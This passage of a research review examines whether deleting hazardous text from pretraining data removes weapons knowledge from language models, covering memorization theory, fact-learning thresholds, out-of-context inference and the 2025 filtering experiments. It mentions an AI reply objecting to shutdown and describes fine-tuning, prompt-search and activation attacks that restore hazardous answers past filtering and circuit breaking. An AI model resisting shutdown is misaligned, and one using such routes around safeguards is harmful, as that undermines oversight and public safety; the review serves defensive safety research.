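Another of their experiments suggests that the timing of a deletion matters. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its final layer, and retrained only that layer on random 70 percent subsets. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The frozen layers had already learned from the images that were later left out and grouped them with others of their class, so leaving them out of the retraining made almost no difference. If language models behave the same way, deleting hazardous text only from the later stages of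 training will achieve little.

### Storing details that don't matter

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks an accurate model must store most of the information in its rare examples, including details irrelevant to the task, and not only their labels.

One of their tasks is to recognize which group an example belongs to. Suppose each example has 10,000 yes-or-no features, and each group fixes 300 of them while the rest are set at random with even odds. Two examples from the same group match on about 5,150 features, and two from different groups match on about 5,000, give or take 50 in each case. A learner that has seen one member of a group can therefore usually recognize another by comparing all 10,000 features. But it can't tell from a single example which 300 were fixed.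 If it discards half the features to save space, the expected difference shrinks to 75, while the number of matches still varies by about 35, so it makes more mistakes.

Their other task is a simplified version of language modelling. Each group has its own random string of *d* bits. A training example contains the name of the group, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the bit that comes next. A test question gives another beginning, of a different length, and asks for the next bit. Since any position may come up, the learner has to keep the whole example. With one example, no errors in the data and a learner whose error is within ε of the best possible, Brown and colleagues show that the model must contain at least

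((*d* + 1)/2) × (1 − *h*(2ε))

bits of information about it, where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). For a string of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.01, that is about 430 of the roughly 500 bits in an average example.

For whole datasets, Brown and colleagues measured how much an observer who already knew the true distribution of the data could still learn about the training examples by inspecting the model. On both tasks, this amount grows in proportion to *nd*, the size of the entire dataset, for any learner with nearly optimal accuracy. The proof holds regardless of how the learner works, but it doesn't show whether anyone could extract the information in practice. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the first task and attacked them by querying them, without looking at their parameters. On average, the attacks recovered more than 97 percent of the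 bits of each singleton.

These results make a single missed document more worrying, since a model might have to store all of it to predict well. The random strings are also a clear case of examples with no overlap, where deletion works best.

### Which hazardous knowledge fits the theory

The theory predicts that deleting the only example of an unrelated group will reduce accuracy on that group to the level of guessing. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, argue that dividing data into groups this way also suits language models. A language model in effect classifies each passage by the token that follows it. Passages with similar meanings form clusters, and many clusters contain only a few training examples.

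The assumption that groups are unrelated is doubtful. Feldman and Zhang describe the theory as presuming that groups differ so much that a learner can't do well on one without having seen a member of it. Brown and colleagues assume in their proofs that groups are independent, which they call a "significant simplification" for language and images, though they think weaker results would hold without it. For filtering, however, independence is the central assumption, because it guarantees that the remaining documents contain no clues to the deleted one.

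Some hazardous knowledge probably comes close to this ideal. Examples include a specific flaw in one version of a program, a setting found only by trial and error, and an experimental result that contradicted what specialists expected. If only one document states such a fact, deleting that document should prevent the model from learning it.

The assumption is clearly false for other hazardous knowledge. A model will still be able to learn explanations that follow from textbook biology after developers delete every document that applies them to a weapon. It will also still be able to learn skills that harmless work teaches, such as planning an experiment, working out why it failed or reading code for errors. Medical and public health writing also repeats many facts about dangerous diseases.

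A real task usually combines both kinds. A written procedure might consist mostly of standard steps, with a few particulars that its author discovered through trial and error. If the procedure were deleted from the training data, a model could still supply the standard steps but would have to guess the particulars. How much protection this gives depends on whether the procedure fails without the particulars and how easily a person could find them elsewhere. A test of only general questions about the subject will understate what a filter has removed, while a test of only obscure particulars will overstate it.

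### When several documents teach the same thing

Hazardous facts often appear in more than one document, which quickly reduces the need to memorize. Feldman and colleagues proved that the irrelevant detail a learner must store shrinks as the number of examples *k* from a group grows. When groups are bell-shaped clouds of points in *d* dimensions, it falls roughly as *d*/*k*, so going from one example to three cuts it to about a third. In Brown and colleagues' feature-matching task, it falls roughly as *d*/4^*k*, because features that agree by chance in two examples often disagree in a third. There, the same increase cuts it to about a sixteenth.

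A model that sees several examples can rely on what they have in common, so no single document is essential and a filter has to catch them all. If ten documents state the same fact and a filter catches each with 98 percent probability, independently of the others, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one gets through. With 50 documents, the chance is 64 percent. In Feldman's model, one surviving example is enough to learn the label of the whole group, although real language models may need to see a fact more often than that.

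Deleting training examples can also make a model more likely to memorize some of those that remain. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) deleted the examples that were most vulnerable to a privacy attack and found that others, previously safe, became vulnerable to the same attack. Whether a model memorizes an example depends on what else is in the data, so an example may become the only one of its kind when the examples most similar to it are removed. A filter could have this effect on a borderline document that it leaves in the corpus, and a memorization score calculated before filtering wouldn't reveal it.

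### Combining facts seen only once

In Feldman's model, an example helps only with members of its own group. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) showed in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorized examples can also help with cases that resemble none of them. They studied linear models in which each input contains a few features from a long list, some common and some very rare. As in the earlier theory of perfect fits, training finds the solution with the smallest norm.

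Suppose the common features of an input contribute 3 to its label, and the model has learned this from plentiful data. One training example adds a rare feature *a* and has the label 5, so *a* must contribute 2. Another adds a rare feature *b* and has the label 4, so *b* must contribute 1. The model can now predict 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for an input with both rare features, even though the two never appeared together in training. Zhou and colleagues proved that a model can learn most rare features this way when their frequencies fall off quickly enough, because few training examples then contain two rare features. If the labels are noisy, the error on a combination of rare features is at most about σ²*t*, where σ² is the variance of the noise and *t* is the number of features that appeared only once in training.

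Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks on adding three handwritten digits. Some training inputs included characters from another collection, Omniglot, with each kind of character appearing exactly once. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results could handle new inputs containing two such characters, but only if they had memorized the training data. When the researchers used strong regularization to prevent memorization, the networks performed much worse.

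A filter that removes only documents containing the full dangerous combination may not remove the capability. If two harmless documents each contain half of the answer, a model that has memorized both might combine them. The developer could prevent this by deleting one of the halves, but would first have to recognize that a harmless document contained part of something hazardous, and would also lose the legitimate uses of that information.

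A model's design affects how readily it combines facts. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, networks that received all three images as a single input did significantly worse on new combinations than networks that processed the images one at a time. Neither result establishes how well a large language model can combine rare facts from its training text.

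## 2022 to 2024: how language models learn rare facts and infer missing ones

Unlike the learner in Feldman's theorem, language models usually have to be trained on a fact many times before they can answer questions about it, so a filter may still work if it misses a handful of documents. But a model can also infer some facts that no document in its training data states, so removing every document that states a hazardous fact may not prevent the model from learning it.

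### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They used name-recognition software to search 2.1 terabytes of text for such pairs. To check the counts, they read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of these contained enough to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant. The counts therefore overstate how often the fact itself appears in the training data, perhaps by a factor of three.

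BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 documents relevant to the question, and more than 55 percent when it contained around 10,000. The gap wasn't simply due to harder questions, because people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on questions that had few, because the original model had seldom answered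 those correctly either.

The experiment supports the basic case for filtering, since deleting the documents removed the answers. But the filter was very imprecise. It deleted about 30 percent of the corpus to remove the answers to several hundred questions, and most of the deleted documents probably didn't contain an answer.

### Small gains, forgetting and thresholds

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues followed individual facts through training. They continued the normal pretraining of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, while adding passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, either repeated word for word or reworded each time. Throughout, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct words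 in test sentences.

The probability jumped each time the model trained on a passage, then sank again. If *R*(*t*) is the share of the gain that remains *t* steps after its peak, the loss between two later moments is roughly

*R*(*t*₁) − *R*(*t*₂) = *a* · log(*t*₂/*t*₁),

where *a* is the rate of forgetting. The model therefore forgets about as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Eventually nothing remains. If a fact comes up again only after that point, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest workable gap the "learnability threshold" and suggest that it explains why models fail to learn rare facts.

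The model learned more at first from a passage repeated word for word than from reworded versions, but it also forgot what it had learned faster. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated statement of a fact were much worse at applying it or combining it with other facts than models trained on varied examples. Ten copies of one document that filtering missed should therefore do less to restore a capability than ten different documents on the same subject.

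Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharper cutoff. They mixed web text with invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25 percent of the training text or less, and its recall improved steadily only above 30 percent. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies recalled almost none at a 30 percent share but 80 percent at a 40 percent share. Longer training hardly helped. At a 20 percent share, training the smaller model on each biography about 3,000 times taught it almost none of them.

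Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity, which training uses wherever it lowers the average loss most. Suppose that the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as *C* + *A*/*M*^α. An extra unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by about α*A*/*M*^(α+1). The same unit spent on a fact that comes up with frequency *f* lowers it by about *f*. The model will therefore learn the fact only if

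*f* > α*A* / *M*^(α+1).

The larger a model is, the less extra capacity reduces its loss on web text, so rarer facts become worth learning. Gu and colleagues used the loss on web text to predict that the threshold frequency for learning a fact would fall as 1/*M*^1.28, where *M* is model size. In their experiments on biographies, it fell as 1/*M*^1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

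A filter that misses some documents may therefore keep a smaller model from learning a fact but not a larger one. Suppose a corpus states a fact 1,000 times, and a model of a certain size needs 100 of those statements to learn it. A filter with 95 percent recall leaves 50, which is too few. But a model ten times larger would need only about 7, so it would still learn the fact. Knowledge of a whole subject should decline more gradually as a filter removes more statements, because the subject contains facts of varying difficulty and frequency. Gu and colleagues still expect each fact to have its own cutoff.

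Which documents the filter misses also matters. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share of the training text fixed but used fewer of them, so each appeared more often. A model that had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies learned about 40 percent of them when the researchers kept only 56 percent. By the same logic, a model will learn more from a thousand missed documents if they all repeat a few facts than if each covers something different.

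### Whether newer and larger models need fewer exposures

No fixed number of exposures guarantees that a model will learn a fact. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters learned invented facts quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at about 1,000. Gu and colleagues found that a model failed to learn biographies after three times as many exposures, but that model was a fifth of the size, and each biography made up less than a millionth of its training text.

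Larger models do need fewer exposures. Chang and colleagues found that a version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar advantage in finished models. They asked 38 models to list ten academic publications on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the publications existed and were relevant. For 16 models of known size, a simple formula accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1:

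quality = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = 1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19.

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of academic works on the topic, which stands in for how much the training data say about it. The smallest and largest topics had 32 and about 1.2 million works. For these, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Topic with 32 works | Topic with 1.2 million works |
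|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Larger models also recalled papers that were more obscure. Among the papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median citation count was 2,419 for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. This is only a correlation, and the number of papers on a topic is a poor measure of how often any one fact appears, because new papers mostly add new facts. But the trend agrees with the controlled experiments.

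Being newer doesn't seem to help by itself. OLMo gained no more from each exposure after training on 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion. Smith and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 recalled publications worse than the older Llama 3.1 of the same size. Differences in training data or method could explain that gap, so it is weak evidence about newer models in general.

Even very large models still have trouble with rare subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on the largest topic, climate change, but only 0.43 on the smallest, preventing school dropout in rural areas. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, likewise report that failures on rare knowledge persist as models grow. For filtering, improvement with scale matters more than these failures, because a filter tested on a small model may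 have left behind enough text to teach a larger one.

### Capabilities that survive in fragments

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its developers had removed web pages that weren't in English from its training data, but GPT-2 could still translate some French into English, though poorly. When they searched the remaining 40 gigabytes of text, they found about 10 megabytes of French, including phrases quoted on English pages alongside their translations.

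GPT-2 learned French from text that the filter had missed, not by inferring it from English. That text was only one part in 4,000 of the corpus, but it contained more than a million words of French. A language is also easier to learn from fragments than a list of unrelated facts is. The same common words and grammatical patterns recur in sentences about different things, so each fragment helps with many others. A model may likewise learn a hazardous subject from the text a filter misses if the subject has its own recurring vocabulary and methods.

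### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

To show that a model can infer something no document states, researchers need to control the hints it sees. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) designed several such experiments in *Connecting the Dots*. With filtering in mind, they tested whether a model could piece together a deleted fact from indirect evidence spread over many documents.

In one task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, to predict the distance and direction between known cities and a place with a meaningless name such as "City 50337". That place was Paris, and the other hidden cities were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't find the answer by picking a close neighbour. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so that the numbers wouldn't match figures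 the model had memorized.

They then asked questions of a kind that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model correctly named the city behind the code name 56 percent of the time. When they asked which food people commonly eat there and offered alternatives from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct food a probability of 57 percent. Both figures are averages over ten fine-tuned models, each trained with different code names and wording.

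Two controls help to rule out simpler explanations. The first checks whether a model merely tends to answer "Paris", using as a baseline how often it gives that answer for the other code names. A model that named one of the five cities at random would have an average baseline of 20 percent. The fine-tuned models consistently beat their baselines. In the second control, the researchers put up to 200 of the distance statements in the prompt of a model that hadn't trained on them and had it answer without writing out any reasoning, which it essentially failed to do correctly. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had identified the cities during training, rather than recalling the distances and working out the answer when asked.

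Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in four other tasks. For example, after training on individual inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, GPT-3.5 could often write down its definition, such as *x* + 14. GPT-4, a more capable model, did better on all four tasks where they compared the two. But the ability was unreliable. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to apply one learned function after another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. They thought models of the time probably could not make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

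The city task also differs from filtering because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new name to that knowledge. A filter would be meant to remove the knowledge about Paris itself. The fine-tuning dataset also consisted entirely of hints, about 5,000 for each hidden city, whereas hints about a hazardous fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this second difference, but note that the diversity of pretraining data might help with such inferences.

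Later work found related behaviour in other settings. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky, though no training example had labelled them risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the city task because in both, a model infers a pattern common to many training examples.

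### Using and combining facts from training

These abilities are forms of out-of-context reasoning, which means using information from training that doesn't appear in the model's input. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, had studied a simpler form, in which the training data contain explicit statements of the facts but no examples of acting on them. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then gave the models an ordinary question in English, told them to reply as Pangolin, and checked whether the replies were in German.

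The models failed when the fine-tuning data repeated each description word for word, but succeeded when the researchers reworded each one in 300 ways. In a harder version, the input named only the company that makes Pangolin, so the models had to combine two facts. They succeeded only some of the time. Larger models did better in both versions.

Combining two facts can be much harder than learning either one. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, including who each person's closest friend was. The models correctly answered 97 percent of questions about single facts, such as a person's date of birth or their friend's name. When asked for the date of birth of a person's closest friend, they were right only 1 or 2 percent of the time.

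Karmim and colleagues then added text to the pretraining data that combined such facts about some of the people. Accuracy on questions requiring two facts rose above 75 percent for these people, even those the researchers had left out of the later fine-tuning, but stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone else. The models had apparently learned particular combinations rather than a general method of combining facts.

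This seems to conflict with the city task, where a model had to identify Paris before it could choose a French food. But GPT-3.5's pretraining data would have included many texts about Paris and French food together, so only the link between Paris and its code name was new. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, both facts were new, and no text connected them. A filter that removes every document connecting two harmless facts might therefore stop a model from immediately combining them.

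However, deleting the connection between two facts should protect much less against a model that reasons in writing, provided that it knows both facts and thinks to look for the connection. Karmim and colleagues required an immediate answer, and their models had at most 774 million parameters. A model that first writes down the friend's name can answer two easy questions instead of one hard one. Karmim and colleagues note that such written reasoning is an existing remedy for the problem.

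### Help from text about something else

A document might also contribute to a capability without containing any fact about the subject. Researchers can look for such documents with influence functions, which, as noted earlier, estimate a training example's effect without retraining. In simplified form, the influence of document *i* on answer *q* is

influence = *g*_q · *H*⁻¹*g*_i.

Here *g*_i lists how the log-probability of the document changes as each parameter changes, and *g*_q does the same for the answer. The matrix *H* describes how steeply the training loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. The influence is large if the parameter changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable, especially if they barely raise the loss on other text. For a language model, *H* is far too large to compute exactly.

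Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, developed an approximation of influence functions that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, they looked for the training passages that had most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages had few words in common with the reply but shared its theme. They included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

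A keyword filter for text about shutting down AI systems would miss the desert story. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence is usually spread over many passages, so deleting the few most influential ones may change little. If technical skills work the same way, some of the text that supports a hazardous skill will look unrelated to it, especially in larger models. It is very uncertain whether they do, because this example concerns an attitude in a conversation, not technical knowledge.

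The estimates are also uncertain. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining data, and cautioned that influence functions can miss large reorganizations of what a model has learned. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in a model's parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. Researchers can use influence functions to choose which documents to delete in an experiment, but they have to retrain the model without those documents to see the effect.

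### What deletion should do to facts and skills

These experiments suggest dividing the knowledge in a hazardous subject into arbitrary facts, derivable facts, and skills made of common parts. Deletion should affect each kind differently, but these effects are predictions that the retraining experiments of 2025 and 2026 only partly test.

An arbitrary fact is one that nothing else in the training data implies, such as an invented person's date of birth. Deleting every statement of it should reduce the model to guessing. Deleting most of them may be enough for a small model if too few remain to teach it the fact, but a larger model may still learn it from those. More reasoning won't help a model that lacks the fact, but giving it a document that states the fact will.

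A model can derive some facts from other things it can learn, such as the identity of City 50337 from its distances to other cities. Deleting the statements of such a fact should make the model slower or less reliable at producing it, but shouldn't remove it permanently. The protection this gives should depend on how many steps the derivation takes, how well the model knows each premise, and whether it can reason in writing. The protection should also weaken as models improve, even if the filter and the corpus stay the same.

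A model can also practise a skill made of common parts, such as planning an experiment, on harmless subjects. Deleting the documents that apply the skill to a dangerous purpose should remove the special vocabulary and any arbitrary facts they contain, but leave most of the skill. Removing the skill itself would mean deleting examples of its harmless uses too, which would make the model worse at those uses.

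Models don't always assemble skills from their parts, though. Gu and colleagues removed every document containing the word "slope" from a collection of mathematical text and added their own examples of calculating the slope of a line. Small models failed at the task until those examples made up a large enough share of the training data, just as they had failed to learn rare biographies. Larger models that know more mathematics might need fewer examples, or none. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether models can develop dangerous capabilities from the harmless data that a filter keeps. Researchers could study this with protein models, which might apply patterns from the proteins they trained on to those that a filter removed.

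## 2025: the first language models retrained without hazardous text

In August 2025, two teams reported on training language models from scratch on text with weapons-related material removed. One team, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, filtered only for biology but tested its models much more thoroughly. In both experiments, the filtered models showed less knowledge of the filtered subjects than the unfiltered models did, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how one measures it.

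### Anthropic's matched pairs of models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score how harmful each document in a pretraining corpus was, and deleted every document that scored above a threshold. They then trained models in pairs, one on the filtered corpus and one on the unfiltered. Deleting documents leaves less text to train on, which could lower a model's scores on everything, so they drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool and trained both models in a pair on the same number of documents. Any difference between the two should then come from which documents they trained on.

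On questions from WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent and the filtered model 30.8 percent, each give or take 0.4. Chen and colleagues describe this fall of 2.9 points as a 33 percent reduction, because they count only the part of a score above the 25 percent that guessing would achieve:

share of capability remaining = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67.

Counting only the points above guessing is reasonable, since a model that knew nothing would still score about 25 percent. But the unfiltered model beat guessing by only 8.7 points, so small errors in the scores change the percentage a lot. If both scores were off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction would be 25 percent or 41 percent. The figure also comes from one of several thresholds that Chen and colleagues tried, so it may slightly overstate the reduction.

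The unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons. Chen and colleagues describe it only as medium-sized, and its score is well below the 46 percent that anyone can get on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer. The experiment is decent evidence that deleting documents specifically reduces knowledge of their subject, since scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. It doesn't show how much knowledge of weapons would remain after filtering in a model otherwise capable enough to help someone build one.

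### The best classifier made the worst filter

Chen and colleagues had no labelled harmful and harmless documents to test their classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. For the harmless documents, it answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. For the harmful ones, a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests answered questions from WMDP.

They compared several kinds of classifier on these documents. One method used two language models, one of them trained on harmful text, and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than the other did. Another gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content and asked whether each document matched it. This method did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled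 examples, scored 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model for a first pass and tested whether adding Sonnet as a second step would improve the filter. Filtering with the small classifier alone had lowered models' scores on the weapons questions. When Sonnet was added, models scored slightly higher than those trained on unfiltered text. The rise may be noise, since deleting text about weapons shouldn't teach a model about weapons, but scores did not fall as the filter's test scores had suggested they would.

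Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. An answer to an exam question sticks to one subject, while a web page may mix harmful and harmless material. They also suspect that a written description of harm leaves out distinctions that a model can learn from labelled examples. When they read a sample of the documents their chosen filter flagged, they found the kind of information they wanted to remove. That supports the filter's precision but not its recall, which depends on what it missed. To find out how well a filter works, a developer has to train a model on the documents it lets through.

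### Two filters and 550 billion tokens

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models in two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens of web text, or about 410 million documents. The second, called annealing, used another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. Computing for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000, which helps explain why few academic groups had tried anything similar.

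Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained two or more technical terms from a list of 6,178. To build the list, the team used a language model to extract candidates from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subjects that WMDP's biology questions cover, then kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its appearances in their collection of biology papers. In the second stage, a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, reviewed the flagged documents and returned those it judged harmless to the corpus. Because nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, the team used a language model to rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would recognize the same knowledge in other forms.

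O'Brien and colleagues compared a "strong" filter with a "weak" one. In pretraining, both deleted every document that the term list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the total. They differed only in annealing, where the strong filter again deleted every flagged document, 9.36 percent of the total, while the weak filter deleted only those the classifier also judged hazardous, 4.96 percent. The filtered models trained twice on some of the remaining documents so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training, even when the team used the classifier in both stages.

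Both filters deleted a lot of harmless text. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the term list missed few hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Even the weak filter removed an article about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled college basketball tournament and a programmer's question about how to stop people reverse-engineering software. O'Brien and colleagues accepted such mistakes because they preferred deleting harmless text to missing hazardous text. They didn't measure precision and recall on the training corpus, which would have meant labelling a large sample of it.

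### Two corrected versions of the exam

WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, and many can be answered from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the four options without the question, and the models still chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. Picking the longest option also works well, probably because a correct statement about a technical subject needs more detail than an invented wrong one. In one question they reproduce, the right option describes exactly what an enzyme does, and the three wrong ones are shorter and vaguer.

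Their first correction was to drop the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone. This left 868 multiple-choice questions. Their second was to use the format in which the model never sees the options together, which researchers call a cloze test. The model's choice is the answer with the highest score,

score = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_L) / *L*,

where *p*₁ to *p*_L are the probabilities of the answer's successive pieces and *L* is its length. Without the division by *L*, short answers would have an advantage, because every additional piece lowers the total. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice, and kept 1,076.

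The table gives the percentage of correct answers for every combination of filters. Guessing would score 25 percent on both tests.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Terms only | Terms only (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier (weak) | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 |
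| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8 | 25.2 |

Every filter lowered both scores, but by very different proportions. By Anthropic's formula, the weak filter removed 50 percent of the multiple-choice capability and 84 percent of the cloze capability. The strong filter removed 42 percent of the multiple-choice capability and all of the cloze capability. With about a thousand questions, chance can easily move a score by a point or two, so the results don't show which of the four filters is best.

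The cloze results suggest that the filtered models could recall almost none of the specific facts. The multiple-choice test also let them compare the options and rule some out, using general biology or patterns learned from other exams. That would explain why their scores stayed well above chance even after the researchers removed the questions that were easiest to guess. The cloze test isn't necessarily the better one, because a person who wants help with a biology problem might well have a few candidate answers in mind, and a model that can pick the most likely one would be somewhat useful.

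O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models scored poorly because the filter had removed practice questions along with the biology. They trained a filtered model and the unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same, and a lack of practice with such questions doesn't explain it.

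The unfiltered model was a modest baseline. The team trained it only until it passed 50 percent on the original biology questions, and it reached 53 percent. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, public models of about the same size trained on far more data, scored 72 and 67 percent. A longer training run would give a filtered model more chances to learn from any hazardous text the filter missed.

### Filtering beside circuit breaking

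O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text, to their unfiltered model and compared the result with filtering. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice test, and filtering did slightly better on the cloze test. Neither harmed general abilities much.

Filtering and circuit breaking were vulnerable to different attacks. When 16 solved questions preceded each new one, the model with circuit breaking answered fewer questions correctly than the filtered models. When an automated search found text that elicited correct answers, the filtered models answered fewer correctly on average. An attack that directly altered the models' internal states raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack only made the models better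 at answering multiple-choice questions.

Models with both safeguards did best across these attacks. The methods differed more under fine-tuning, which undid circuit breaking quickly and filtering much more slowly.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts, then added the rewritten papers to the annealing data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and on some tests the models' scores went up. A model can't learn true facts from consistently false papers, but it may learn what the subject sounds like, and they think this helped it exploit patterns in the questions. The same effect could explain some of the recovery that researchers measure after fine-tuning on real papers.

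### When the answer is in the input

Filtering removes knowledge from a model's parameters, but many deployed models can also look up information on the web. In an open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues asked models 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. They report that a filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. They think the small remaining gap may arise because the best answers combine the abstract with background knowledge.

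Circuit breaking worked much better here, because hazardous text in the input disrupts the model just as a hazardous question does. A model with this safeguard often failed to give an answer that was in the passage it had just read. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers and then supplied the abstract, both safeguards failed, separately and together.

The test amounts to a search that always returns only the right passage. A real search would go wrong more often, especially if the model lacked the knowledge to generate good search terms, but it can also return far more than an abstract.

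O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model. This is convincing if the answer is a sentence that anyone could find and understand, but less so if the person would have to compare 30 technical papers or read one that assumes years of training. A model that can do this quickly and explain the result in plain language supplies some of the expertise the person lacks.

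The open-book test doesn't show whether a filtered model would help a non-expert who already has the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues describe the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. If so, that person doesn't need the model. But they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the questions, for a PhD-level open-book exam that requires solid background knowledge. If the questions are that hard, the filtered models answered questions that most people couldn't answer from the same abstract. A trial with non-experts, some with the model and some with only a search engine, would give a much better answer.

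A developer that runs its own search tool can also check the pages the tool returns before the model reads them. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which would give a monitoring system more text to check for danger. This helps only as long as the model writes its reasoning down. Neither measure works for a model that someone has downloaded and supplied with their own documents.

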